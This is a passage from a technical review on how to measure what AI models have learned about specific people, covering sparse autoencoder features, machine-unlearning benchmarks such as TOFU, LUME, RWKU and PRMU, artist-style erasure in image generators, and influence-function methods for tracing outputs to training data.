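*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows that a feature can respond strongly to a name without having much effect on the model's answer. The experiment used GPT-2 small, an old and simple model, and prompts in which one of two people gives the other an object and the model must name the recipient. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) found features that responded strongly to particular first names. Removing one weakened the model's preference for the right name, but the model was still right on 98% of prompts with 15 removed at once. The more selectively a feature responded, the less it tended to affect the answer (correlation −0.56). When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features often kept responding but had much less effect on the answer. The names were ordinary first names, not those of known individuals, but a feature for a real person could also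 respond without much affecting the model's answers.

SAEs also tend not to outperform simpler tools when the tester already knows what to look for. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation with 113 detection tasks, including deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the hidden states, probably because an SAE loses some information when it reconstructs those states. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. On this view, an SAE might help an auditor notice unexpected associations with a name, but a well-controlled linear probe would be a better test of a specific suspicion.

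Detectors also tend to do worse on unfamiliar data. *HalluSAE* (2026), which uses SAE features to detect when a model is making things up, scored 0.93 on data like its training data and 0.80 on other data. A detector validated on celebrities is therefore likely to do worse on people who are not famous.

Munigety describes a newer approach, natural language autoencoders, which translate hidden states into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on three Claude models. One copy of the model writes a description of a hidden state, and a second copy tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt state is close to the original. A tester could use these descriptions to see what a model associates with a name without choosing a list of facts in advance.

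But the descriptions sometimes contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and more training didn't make these less frequent. The descriptions were right about broad themes more often than about specific details, which is a serious drawback for anyone checking a birthplace or an employer. The network that writes the descriptions also starts as a copy of the model under test, so it may be able to guess facts about a person from their name just as well as that model can.

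## Removing a person and measuring what changes

A tester who can change a model's weights can also make the model forget a person and see what else it loses. *Machine unlearning* tries to remove the effect of some training data without retraining the model from scratch. The data to remove is the *forget set*, and the data to keep is the *retain set*. Researchers study unlearning mainly for privacy and copyright, but their benchmarks also measure what a model has learned about individuals. To score a method, they have to test the model before and after unlearning, both on the person it should forget and on other people whose information it should retain.

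### What the damage can reveal

Suppose a tester removes a model's knowledge of one Finnish architect, and the model can no longer name her buildings. If it still answers questions about other Finnish architects as accurately as before, it probably stored the facts about her separately. If those answers get worse too, the model may represent all of these architects with the same internal features, so removing its knowledge of her harms its knowledge of the others. Or the removal method may have been crude and damaged the model in general.

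Testing unrelated people as well helps to separate these explanations. If Δ is the fall in a group's score, then

$$\text{specific loss} = \Delta_{\text{target}} - \Delta_{\text{unrelated}}, \qquad \text{spillover} = \Delta_{\text{neighbours}} - \Delta_{\text{unrelated}}$$

If the model loses 50 points on the architect, 20 on other Finnish architects and 5 on Brazilian footballers, the specific loss is 45 (50 − 5) and the spillover is 15 (20 − 5). A crude method would lower the model's scores on everybody about equally, so its spillover would be close to zero.

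Spillover is only moderate evidence of shared features, because it can depend on the removal method. The tester should try several methods and adjust them so that the model forgets the architect equally well with each. If one method leaves the model's knowledge of her colleagues intact, the facts about her can be separated from the facts about them.

A drop in performance only on the target person can also mislead, because a filter that blocks the architect's name would cause the same drop without removing anything the model has learned.

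### Invented authors and a real counterfactual

After successful unlearning, the architect's score should fall to what a model without her data would get, but that score is usually unknown. In *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned two small language models on this data, then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of each original model on only the remaining authors.

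That copy is a true counterfactual model. Like the model under test, it has learned the format of the questions and what the invented authors tend to be like, so both models have the same generic skill. TOFU has since become the standard test for unlearning in language models, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025).

Maini and colleagues compare the two models with a *truth ratio*, which they calculate for each question *q* about a forgotten author:

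$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here *ã* is a reworded version of the true answer, the *â<sub>i</sub>* are five false answers in similar wording, and the exponents adjust for the number of tokens in each answer. For the invented author Carmen Montenegro, the true answer says her main genre is historical fiction, and a false one says romance. The true answer is reworded because fine-tuning makes the exact training sentence unusually likely. If the adjusted probability is 0.6 for the true answer and averages 0.3 for the false ones, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio should be closer to 1 for a model that doesn't know the author, though some answers are more likely than others for any author.

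The team doesn't set a pass mark for the ratio. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two distributions:

$$D = \sup_r \left| F_{\text{unlearned}}(r) - F_{\text{counterfactual}}(r) \right|$$

where *F(r)* is the share of questions with a ratio of *r* or less. The p-value of this test is the *forget quality*. A low value means that the two models are clearly different. This also catches a model that has forgotten too much. If a model has a ratio of 3 on every question, it is avoiding the truth in a way that a model that had never encountered the author would not.

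A high p-value doesn't measure how much the model has forgotten, though. Two authors provide only 40 questions, so the distributions can differ by about 30 percentage points before the p-value falls below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, they can differ by about 10 points.

None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried worked well. With two authors to forget, Llama-2-7B's forget quality never exceeded 0.01. With more authors, some versions passed the test, but by then they were unusable and often wrote gibberish. A later method, in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), scored 0.99 with two authors, the case where the test is least demanding. In the same paper's tests with 10 or 20 authors, the older methods produced mostly nonsense, so their answers were much less similar to the true ones than the counterfactual model's were. Nonsense is a sign of damage, because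 a model that has never learned about an author can still write a sensible wrong answer.

When Maini and colleagues used one method to remove ten invented authors from Llama, the model's performance fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts. They take this as evidence that the model's knowledge of similar subjects is entangled. But the model had also learned all the invented authors at the same time and in the same format, so the method may instead have weakened whatever the model had learned most recently.

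### Random phone numbers

*LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) separates these explanations better, because many of its facts are unrelated to each other. The benchmark contains 405 invented people, each with a birth date, phone number, email address, home address and American social security number, as well as 589 biographies of real people from Wikipedia and 393 invented short stories. The team fine-tuned two OLMo models on all of this and tried to remove about half of each set.

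On the larger model, three of the four methods reduced scores to zero, and scores on the data to keep fell rapidly along with scores on the data to forget. The fourth method, negative preference optimization (NPO), did somewhat better, but its scores also fell on both. One person's random phone number gives no information about another's, so shared facts can't explain why the model lost both. The methods must have damaged something more general, such as the ability to recall details of this kind. The models' scores on a general knowledge exam also fell considerably.

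A score of zero is also too low for the forgotten people. Every email address in LUME has the form firstname_lastname@me.com, so a model trained only on the retained people could work out a forgotten person's address from the name. It should correctly answer about one in five of the questions about personal details.

A membership test on the real biographies also showed that one unlearning method caused too much forgetting. The test's AUC was 1.0 before unlearning and should have fallen to 0.5, the level of guessing. With that method it kept falling below 0.5, so the model gave the forgotten biographies lower probability than ones it had never seen. Somebody could use that difference to work out whose data had been removed. With NPO, the AUC stayed high, which suggests that much of the information remained in the model.

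### Famous people and no counterfactual

Models learn about real people from many documents during their main training, which may make them harder to remove. In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) tested this on LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that accepts text and images. Removing 50 invented people they had added by fine-tuning lowered the model's score on a general test of image understanding by at most about 10%, while removing 20 celebrities it already knew lowered the score by more than 90%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the team used a small adapter for the invented people but apparently not for the celebrities, and adapters tend to do less damage.

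For *RWKU* (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) chose 200 very famous real people and wrote 13,131 questions about them, keeping only questions that Llama 3 8B could already answer. Another 11,379 questions cover related subjects found through links on each person's Wikipedia page. If the target is Stephen King, the model should forget who wrote *The Shining* but remember who played Jack Torrance in the film. The unlearning method receives only the person's name and has to produce its own forget set, usually by having the model write about the person.

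The table shows Llama 3 8B's scores when the team removed one person at a time. Each score is roughly the percentage of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the right order.

| Method | Target, fill in the blank | Target, direct questions | Related subjects, direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent (makes the forget set less likely) | 39.1 | 31.6 | 73.6 |
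| NPO (a gentler version of gradient ascent) | 33.4 | 21.0 | 69.9 |
| Training to answer "I do not know" | 72.7 | 13.4 | 45.6 |
| Steering internal activity | 29.8 | 33.6 | 38.8 |
| Telling the model to act as if it had forgotten | 26.2 | 1.9 | 46.5 |

The damage to related subjects depends on the method. Gradient ascent and steering had similar effects on direct questions about the target, but the model's score on related subjects fell 12 points with gradient ascent and 47 with steering. A tester who had tried only steering might have concluded that the model could hardly separate Stephen King from related subjects.

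The last row is even clearer evidence, because that method only adds an instruction to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The model still lost 39 points on related subjects, probably because it applied the instruction too widely.

RWKU also has no counterfactual model, so nobody knows what the right score after unlearning would be. A model that had never encountered Stephen King could probably still guess from his name that he speaks English. If so, pushing the score to zero would remove generic skill as well as knowledge of King, and a score of 1.9 is not necessarily nearly perfect forgetting.

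### People who resemble the target

The related subjects in RWKU include things such as films, so they don't show whether similar people suffer. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *PRMU*, a benchmark from August 2026 for models that accept text and images, test this directly. They cover 1,080 public figures, from the very famous to the much less prominent, with 50,649 text questions and 41,303 questions that use images. For each target, they pick the five people with the highest similarity score:

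$$s = N_1 + N_2 - \Delta N_3 - \Delta N_4 + N_5$$

*N*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the two people share an occupation and 0 if not, and *N*<sub>2</sub> is the same for nationality. Δ*N*<sub>3</sub> is the difference in their birth years and Δ*N*<sub>4</sub> is the difference in their popularity, both scaled to between 0 and 1. *N*<sub>5</sub> is the similarity of their photographs, measured with CLIP.

The team removed 150 people at once from Qwen3-VL-8B with several methods, including its own, called SGPE. These are the scores on open text questions:

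| Group | Before | Gradient ascent | SGPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 77.7 | 59.3 | 39.9 |
| Similar people | 75.2 | 58.5 | 57.8 |
| Unrelated people | 76.3 | 60.0 | 60.5 |

Gradient ascent lowered scores by 18.4 points for the targets and 16.3 points for unrelated people, so the loss specific to the targets was only 2.1 points. The spillover to similar people was 0.4 points. One would expect these results from a crude method, and they give almost no evidence of shared features. For this model and type of question, they don't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that scores fall much more for similar people than for unrelated ones.

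Removing many people at once is part of the problem. When the team used gradient ascent on one person at a time, scores fell 25 points for the target and 10 points for unrelated people.

SGPE had a specific loss of 22 points. It adds a gate that applies its changes more strongly when a prompt seems to be about a target, so the loss is selective partly because the gate can recognize the targets. The result therefore doesn't show that the model stored the targets separately.

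### Forget sets that don't match what the model knows

People who ask for deletion can list facts about themselves, but they can't see which of those facts the model has learned. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the list doesn't match what the model learned. The test used 20 of TOFU's invented authors, with 15 facts about each, of which the model learned ten. In the first run, the forget set contained only five of those ten facts. In the second, it also included the five facts that the model had never learned. Both runs used gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B.

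| Average probability of the true answer | Before | Five learned facts in the forget set | Five unlearned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned facts in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned facts left out of it | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the first run, the facts left out of the forget set fell by 0.37, while facts about other authors fell by 0.34. The model therefore forgot the rest of a person's life hardly any faster than it forgot strangers. To check this more closely, Kim and colleagues estimated how much one step of unlearning on a forget set *F* raises the model's loss (its average NLL) on other data *D*:

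$$\Delta L(D) \approx \eta\, \langle g_F, g_D \rangle$$

Here *η* is the step size and each *g* is a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. If the gradients point the same way, forgetting *F* also damages *D*. The effect on the omitted facts stayed close to zero after the damage to other authors was subtracted.

This suggests that the model stored each fact separately, with no single store for the person. That seems to conflict with Yona and colleagues' finding that some neurons in Qwen2.5 could disrupt recall about a whole subject. But Kim and colleagues taught their model each fact as a separate question and answer, which may have kept the facts apart. A model that learns about someone from thousands of connected articles could store that person differently.

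The damage was worse when the deletion request included facts the model had never learned. Recall of the requested facts fell only slightly further, but the probability of true answers about other authors dropped from 0.658 to 0.412. The model had no specific knowledge of the added facts to remove, so the training mostly weakened abilities that it also used for other people. This is also a risk with facts a model can guess. If a deletion request includes the architect's native language, and the model only inferred Finnish from her name, removing that answer may damage what it knows about other Finns.

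Kim and colleagues' solution, CONFS, asks the model about the person, breaks the answers into single facts and asks follow-up questions. It then drops claims that the model doesn't repeat consistently. On TOFU, 54% of the facts in the resulting forget sets were still ones the model had not been taught, compared with 68% for RWKU's approach and 91% for simply asking the model to list facts. CONFS also did the least damage to what the model had learned about other authors. A consistent answer can still be a guess, though, and Kim and colleagues keep consistent answers even if they are false, because the model would still give them to users. A method such as WikiMem, which compares the real name with similar ones, could help remove some of the guesses.

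### Forgetting one painter

For image models, the equivalent question is whether a model can lose Van Gogh's style and still paint like other post-impressionists. *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), an early benchmark for removing styles, controls the training in much the same way as TOFU. Testers fine-tune Stable Diffusion on stylized pictures labeled separately by style and object, and train a classifier on the same pictures to check the results. This shows whether removing a style also damages the model's ability to produce objects or other styles.

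Later studies mostly remove real artists from existing models. One common test uses 200 artists, of whom 100 should be forgotten and 100 kept. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) and *Set You Straight* (2025) both score it with CLIP, which measures how well each picture fits a prompt with the artist's name:

$$H_a = \text{CLIP}_{\text{kept}} - \text{CLIP}_{\text{erased}}$$

This difference works much like the specific loss, but very different outcomes can produce similar values. In *Semantic Surgery*, a method called ESD-u scored 19.55 for the kept artists and 19.66 for the erased ones. In *Set You Straight*, a method called FMN scored 28.90 and 29.63. Both differences are slightly below zero, but ESD-u had damaged every style and FMN had left nearly all of them intact. The two averages also can't show whether the styles of artists close to an erased one were damaged more than the rest.

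Tests with fewer artists could answer that, but the usual choices of artists are poor. *SHIFT* (2026) removes Van Gogh and checks that the model can still imitate "similar artists", namely Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio. None of them is a post-impressionist, and two of them died more than a century before Van Gogh was born. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same five, along with five modern names. Success on these lists shows that a model can stop imitating Van Gogh and still imitate Rembrandt, but not whether it could still imitate closer neighbors such as Gauguin or Cézanne.

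There is some reason to expect that removing one artist's style from an image model would also make the model worse at imitating other artists of the same movement. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) measured how much each part of an image model contributes when a method removes something. The effect was spread over more parts for artists' styles than for objects or celebrities, so changing only a few parts was less effective for styles. A style that depends on many parts of a model is more likely to share some of them with related styles, but the study did not measure how much two artists of the same movement have in common.

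*EGLOCE* (2026) points out that CLIP mostly misses fine texture such as Van Gogh's brushstrokes, so a method can lower the CLIP score without visibly changing the picture. A method may also break the link between a style and the artist's name while leaving the style in the model. In *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025), several older methods meant to remove Van Gogh left models that still produced pictures close to his work when the prompt was "The Starry Night".

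### When a failed answer doesn't mean absence

The same problem affects facts about people. In the RWKU results, Llama 3 failed most direct questions after it was trained to say "I do not know", but it still answered most fill-in-the-blank questions correctly. Jin and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted text about the targets, and it did no worse after this training than before. The model had learned to decline questions about these people, but it still held most of the information about them.

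In other tests, the drop in accuracy also depended on the form of the question. After gradient ascent on 150 people in PRMU, Qwen3-VL-8B did much worse on open questions about them, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions only fell from 94.6% to 94.3%. In PULSE, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 9.6% on questions that showed a forgotten person's photograph, and from 76.8% to 35.2% on text-only questions. Kawakami and colleagues suspect that unlearning mainly broke the link between the face and the facts.

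Audits designed to find leftover knowledge have repeatedly found it. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded that models supposed to have forgotten invented authors or famous people retained some of that knowledge. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models that failed a direct question could often still use the same fact to answer an indirect one. How often this happened varied widely with the model, the method and the kind of reasoning.

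An audit needs controls too, because a question that helps an unlearned model find the right answer might also help a model that never learned about the person, for example by narrowing down the options. With TOFU, an auditor can ask the counterfactual model the same questions and count only the difference as leftover knowledge. With famous people, the best substitute is to ask about control names.

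The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, September 2026) distinguishes *suppression*, which blocks an output but may leave the information recoverable, from unlearning, which aims to remove the information's influence from the weights. It defines exact unlearning as producing the same distribution of possible models as retraining without the data. Matching a retrained model's answers on a limited set of prompts can't establish this. The survey also recommends repeating the tests after later updates, because suppressed information may return. A correct answer that a model retrained without the person's data couldn't give is therefore strong evidence that knowledge of the person remains, but a wrong answer or a refusal is much weaker evidence that it has gone.

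## Tracing outputs back to a person's data

Attribution starts with something the model has produced, such as a portrait or a birthplace, and estimates which training items it came from, whereas unlearning starts with a person and measures what the model loses. The usual tool for attribution is the *influence function*, which estimates, without retraining the model, how an output would change if a training item had been missing. If these estimates were accurate enough, a tester could measure person-specific knowledge without a counterfactual model.

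### A model that averages ten numbers

An influence function works out what would happen if a training item counted slightly less, then assumes that the same trend continues until the item counts for nothing. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, derive the estimated change in a quantity *m* after the removal of an item *z*:

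$$\Delta m \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\theta, z)$$

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *N* is the number of training items, and *ℓ* is the model's loss on the item being traced. The tester chooses the output measure *m*, which could be the probability of a certain answer. The gradient ∇*ℓ* gives the direction in which removing the item would push the weights. The curvature matrix *H* describes how quickly the model gets worse on its training data as the weights move, and its inverse determines how far they move, which is farther in directions that the data constrains less. The gradient ∇*m* converts that movement into a change in the output.

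A simple example is a model with one weight, *θ*, that learns the average of ten numbers. Its loss on a number *x* is ½(*θ* − *x*)². Suppose the average is 5, and three of the numbers are 14 and belong to one person. The gradient of the loss on a 14 is 5 − 14 = −9, and the curvature is 1. The output is the weight itself, so its gradient is also 1. The estimated shift in the average from removing one 14 is therefore −9/10 = −0.9. The other nine numbers add up to 36 and average 4, so the true shift is −1.0.

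To predict the effect of removing all three numbers, the standard method adds up their individual estimates, which gives a shift of −2.7. The remaining seven numbers add up to 8, so their average is about 1.14 and the true shift is about −3.86. The prediction is off because the formula divides by ten even though only seven numbers are left.

In this example, the formula captures 90% of the true change for one number and 70% for three. In a real collection, the size of the error depends on the person's share of the data that constrains the same weights, rather than their share of the whole collection. A woman may supply only a few thousand photographs to a collection of billions of items, but nearly all of the examples that determine how the model responds to her name. Adding up the influence of her photographs could then badly underestimate how much removing them would change the model.

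A person's data also tends to be repetitive and, as with near-copies of a document, removing any single item may change little. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for how items in a group *S* act together on a target *f*:

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^{\top} u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\, u_S^{\top} H_f\, u_S, \qquad u_S = \sum_{z \in S} H^{-1}\nabla \ell(\theta, z)$$

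where *H<sub>f</sub>* is the curvature of the target. They compared the estimates with real retraining on six combinations of small models and data sets, using groups of similar items. The plain sum had almost no correlation with the true effects in the hardest cases. The new term gave the highest rank correlation in all six, with an improvement of up to 0.67.

This corrects for how the target responds to a change in the weights, but not for errors in estimating how far the weights move. In the averaging example, the output is the weight itself, so *H<sub>f</sub>* is zero and the estimate stays at −2.7. If the target were instead the loss on a value of 14, the actual rise after the removal would be 42.2. The plain sum predicts a rise of 24.3, and the extra term increases that only to 27.9. An older method tries to correct the estimate of how far the weights move, but it was unstable in the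 same tests.

### Three difficulties with image generators

The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight. For a small image generator with 35.7 million weights, that makes about 1.3 quadrillion entries, which would take up roughly five petabytes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores interactions between layers and replaces the matrix for each layer *l* with a combination of two much smaller ones:

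$$H_l \approx A_l \otimes B_l$$

*A<sub>l</sub>* comes from the layer's inputs and *B<sub>l</sub>* from the gradients at its outputs. The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of *A<sub>l</sub>* multiplies the whole of *B<sub>l</sub>*. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full matrix would have a trillion entries, while *A<sub>l</sub>* and *B<sub>l</sub>* have a million each. The computer can also invert the two small matrices separately.

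With this approximation, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found influential images more reliably than with TRAK, an earlier method that compresses the gradients at random. But the predicted changes were often the wrong size, and the formula frequently predicted that removing a group of images would lower the model's loss on a generated picture when retraining without them mostly raised it. They consider the method useful for exploration but think it needs more work before anyone relies on its numbers in a copyright dispute.

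The loss itself may be the wrong thing to measure. An image generator's loss compares the noise it predicts with the noise that was really there, so two models can be equally wrong in different ways. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, give the example of a model trained on cats and dogs that draws a cat. After retraining without cats, the same starting noise produces a dog, yet the loss may hardly change. Their method, DAS, compares the two models' predictions directly:

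$$\tau(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \epsilon_{\theta\setminus z}(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

*x<sub>t</sub>* is the generated picture with noise added at step *t*, and *θ*∖*z* is the model trained without item *z*. DAS estimates that model's weights instead of retraining it. To check the idea, the team regenerated 60 pictures after removing 1,000 random training images. The change in each picture correlated at 0.485 with the change in the model's predictions, but only at 0.257 with the change in loss.

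The remaining difficulty comes from the noise levels, or timesteps. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* that gradients are much larger at some timesteps than at others. Since training picks timesteps at random, an image can look influential because of the timestep it was assigned. When the team changed only the timestep for 500 images that seemed to have no influence on a picture, the images rose an average of 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000. Scaling the gradients to a standard length reduces this bias.

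*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, September 2026) addresses all three difficulties with a method called TID. A diffusion model's *score* is the direction in which it would change a noisy picture to make it more plausible. TID estimates how much this direction would change, around the generated picture, if a training item were missing. It uses K-FAC for the curvature, scales the gradients, and adds the same noise to the generated picture and every training image. On a set of small photographs, accuracy fell by 9.3% when the team measured the loss instead of the score, and by 9.2% when each image got its own noise.

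Both DAS and TID square the change, which makes it even harder to score a whole person. Suppose each of ten photographs moves the model's prediction by one unit in the same direction. Removing all ten would move it by ten units, which gives a squared change of 100, but the ten separate scores add up to only 10. If the photographs moved the prediction in opposite directions, the sum would be too high. A squared score also doesn't show whether a photograph made the generated face more or less like the person.

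### Checking the estimates by retraining

Researchers usually test these methods by training new models on random subsets of the data, often half of it. For each subset *S<sub>b</sub>*, they add up the attribution scores *τ<sub>i</sub>* of the items in it and see whether the totals put the retrained models in the right order. The result is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS):

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{m(\theta_{S_b})\big\}_b,\; \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_b}\tau_i\big\}_b\Big)$$

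where *ρ* is the rank correlation and *m* is measured on the retrained model. The table gives the scores from the DAS study for generated pictures. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of things like cats and trucks, and ArtBench-5 contains paintings in five styles. D-TRAK is a version of TRAK that replaces the loss with the size of the model's prediction, a change its developers made because it worked better in tests.

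| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of CLIP embeddings | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| TRAK | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| D-TRAK | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| DAS | 0.24 | 0.33 |

DAS is clearly the best of these, but a correlation of 0.33 is too low to support a claim about any one person. The test is also weak evidence about people, because a random half of the data still contains about half of each person's pictures. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that with enough training data, the probability of generating a given picture stayed nearly the same whichever half they removed. It might still change if they removed everything about the person in the picture.

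Liu and colleagues use a more direct check. They find the top 2% of training images for each generated picture, remove all of them, retrain the model, and generate the pictures again from the same starting noise. They then do the same with an equal number of random images. The AUC measures how often the pictures change more after the targeted removal than after the random one. These are averages over four measures of image similarity:

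| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of CLIP embeddings | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| DAS | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| MUCS | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| TID | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| TIDE | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

MUCS makes the model unlearn the generated picture, then identifies the training images that the model handles differently afterward. TIDE is a small network trained to imitate TID's rankings, and it can trace a picture in milliseconds. In a removal test on the paintings in ArtBench-10, removing the images TID chose had far more effect than removing random ones. On MS-COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs, choosing images by their CLIP similarity to the generated picture did almost as well as DAS. Because the test removes a large group of images at once, it can't show whether the highest-ranked image in the group contributed the most.

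### Scoring whole artists and celebrities

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, tested attribution for whole people: 258 post-impressionist artists and 50 celebrities. Their method uses the *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory for dividing credit among people who produced something together. For contributor *i* out of *n*, it is

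$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big]$$

where *F(S)* measures a model trained on the data of the people in *S*. The formula averages how much a person adds to every possible combination of the others. Trying all the combinations is impossible, so the team sampled some of them. It also shrank the model and fine-tuned it briefly on each combination instead of retraining it, which took 10.5 minutes per combination for the artists.

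For the artists, the Shapley estimates had an LDS of 0.61. Summing TRAK's scores for each artist's pictures gave −0.08, and summing D-TRAK's gave 0.11. Averaging attractiveness ratings of each artist's pictures did better than both, at 0.25. Leaving out one artist at a time scored only 0.04, probably because removing one artist out of 258 makes less difference than the random variation between training runs. For the celebrities, the Shapley estimates scored 0.26, only slightly better than a simple pixel comparison at 0.22.

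This is good evidence against summing scores for single images, but it doesn't show that anyone can trace a style or face to its owner. The team measured how attractive the generated paintings were and how demographically varied the faces were, not whether anyone was recognizable. The training paintings also all had the same prompt, "a Post-Impressionist painting", so this training didn't teach the model to link artists' names to their styles. The same method could measure similarity to an artist's real work, but each artist would need a separate set of measurements.

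### Ensembles that can leave someone out

Another approach is to set up training so that outputs can be traced later. In *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Dai and Gifford (2023) train several models on overlapping parts of the data and average their predictions to make each picture. To see what a picture would look like without a particular training item, they switch off every model trained on that item and generate the picture again from the same noise.

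Each item gets a code of ones and zeros, and model number *i* trains on every item with a 1 in position *i*. All codes contain the same number of ones. Items that belong together can share a code, so a developer could give each person a different code. With 20 models and ten ones per code, this would cover up to 184,756 people. Leaving someone out would switch off the ten models trained on their data, and at least one of the remaining ten would have trained on any other given person's data. But if two people's codes were nearly the same, switching off one person's models would also remove most of the other's contribution.

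Dai and Gifford tested the idea with handwritten digits, using seven models and a code for each of seven digits. When they left out the digit in a picture, the new picture showed a different digit 93% of the time. When they left out one of the other digits, this still happened 43% of the time. They couldn't tell how much of the 43% came from using fewer models, since leaving out any digit left only four of the seven. The 43% is therefore comparable to the score for a control name, and up to 50 percentage points of the effect are specific to the digit.

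This method comes closer than the others here to a counterfactual model for a whole person. But the developer has to set it up in advance and group everything about each person under one code, including pictures captioned with a different spelling of the name. Each model also trains on only part of the data, which may make the pictures worse.

### Tracing one style or one face

A generated picture combines many things, and the most influential images may have nothing to do with the person in it. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, show this with a pencil drawing of Pikachu, the Pokémon character. TRAK mostly finds other pencil drawings, while their method finds pictures of Pikachu. It does this by measuring influence on the difference between two predictions:

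$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t; c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t; c_-)$$

where *c* is the full prompt and *c*<sub>−</sub> is the prompt without the concept, here "pencil drawing".

To test Concept-TRAK, the team trained an image generator on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, then had it draw a red triangle. They used Concept-TRAK to trace the shape and the color separately to training images. Of the top ten images it returned, 80% had the right shape and 90% had the right color. DAS always returned triangles but never anything red. In a similar test with photographs of faces, where no training image showed a smiling man with glasses, Concept-TRAK found the right attribute 97% of the time and DAS 67%.

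These tests check whether the images contain the concept, not whether the model needed them to learn it, so a good image search might pass too. The team's test on Stable Diffusion has the same limitation. The method had to find a few example pictures among 100,000 others. Those examples had taught the system a new word, but its main weights stayed frozen, so they hadn't changed the model's ability to draw.

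The method could still be adapted to isolate one artist by naming Sisley in *c* and Monet in *c*<sub>−</sub>. Much of what the model associates with impressionism then cancels out, as it does in the comparison between colleagues in the style tests. If *c*<sub>−</sub> names nobody, the difference includes all of those associations.

### Tracing facts about people

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues ran the best check so far for language models in *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They trained small models on Wikipedia and tested them on facts that link two names, such as a person and a birthplace. For the facts the model had learned, they removed every sentence that contained both names. They also removed sentences with only one of the names if that name appeared fewer than 30,000 times, which for most people would mean nearly every sentence that names them. They then trained a new model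 on what was left.

The original model got 20.5% of 3,221 facts right, and the new model got 17.3% right. The new model missed only 261 facts that the original got right, and it got some others right that the original had missed, because there were fewer wrong answers to confuse with the right one. It may still have gotten some facts right because the filter missed different forms of a name. Others were probably guessable, in which case the right answers never depended on the sentences the filter removed.

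The team then used influence functions only on facts that had disappeared, to see whether they would find the removed sentences. It compared each sentence's influence on the true answer with its influence on a false one:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^{+}) - I(z, s^{-})$$

where *s*<sup>+</sup> is a true statement, such as "Paris is in France", and *s*<sup>−</sup> is the same statement with a wrong answer. At best, 26% of the top ten sentences contained both names. On a different collection of texts the figure was 35%. That is far better than picking at random from more than five million sentences, but most of the top results didn't state the fact. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of them mentioned only one of the names, and 22% were fragments without a verb, such as a place and a date.

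A sentence with only one name isn't necessarily a mistake, because it may have taught the model to recognize the name or made a certain answer more likely in general. But someone who wants a false claim about them corrected may get a list of pages that don't contain it. Larger models have similar problems. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. In another study they cite, ordinary keyword search was better than an influence method at finding text that stated the fact.

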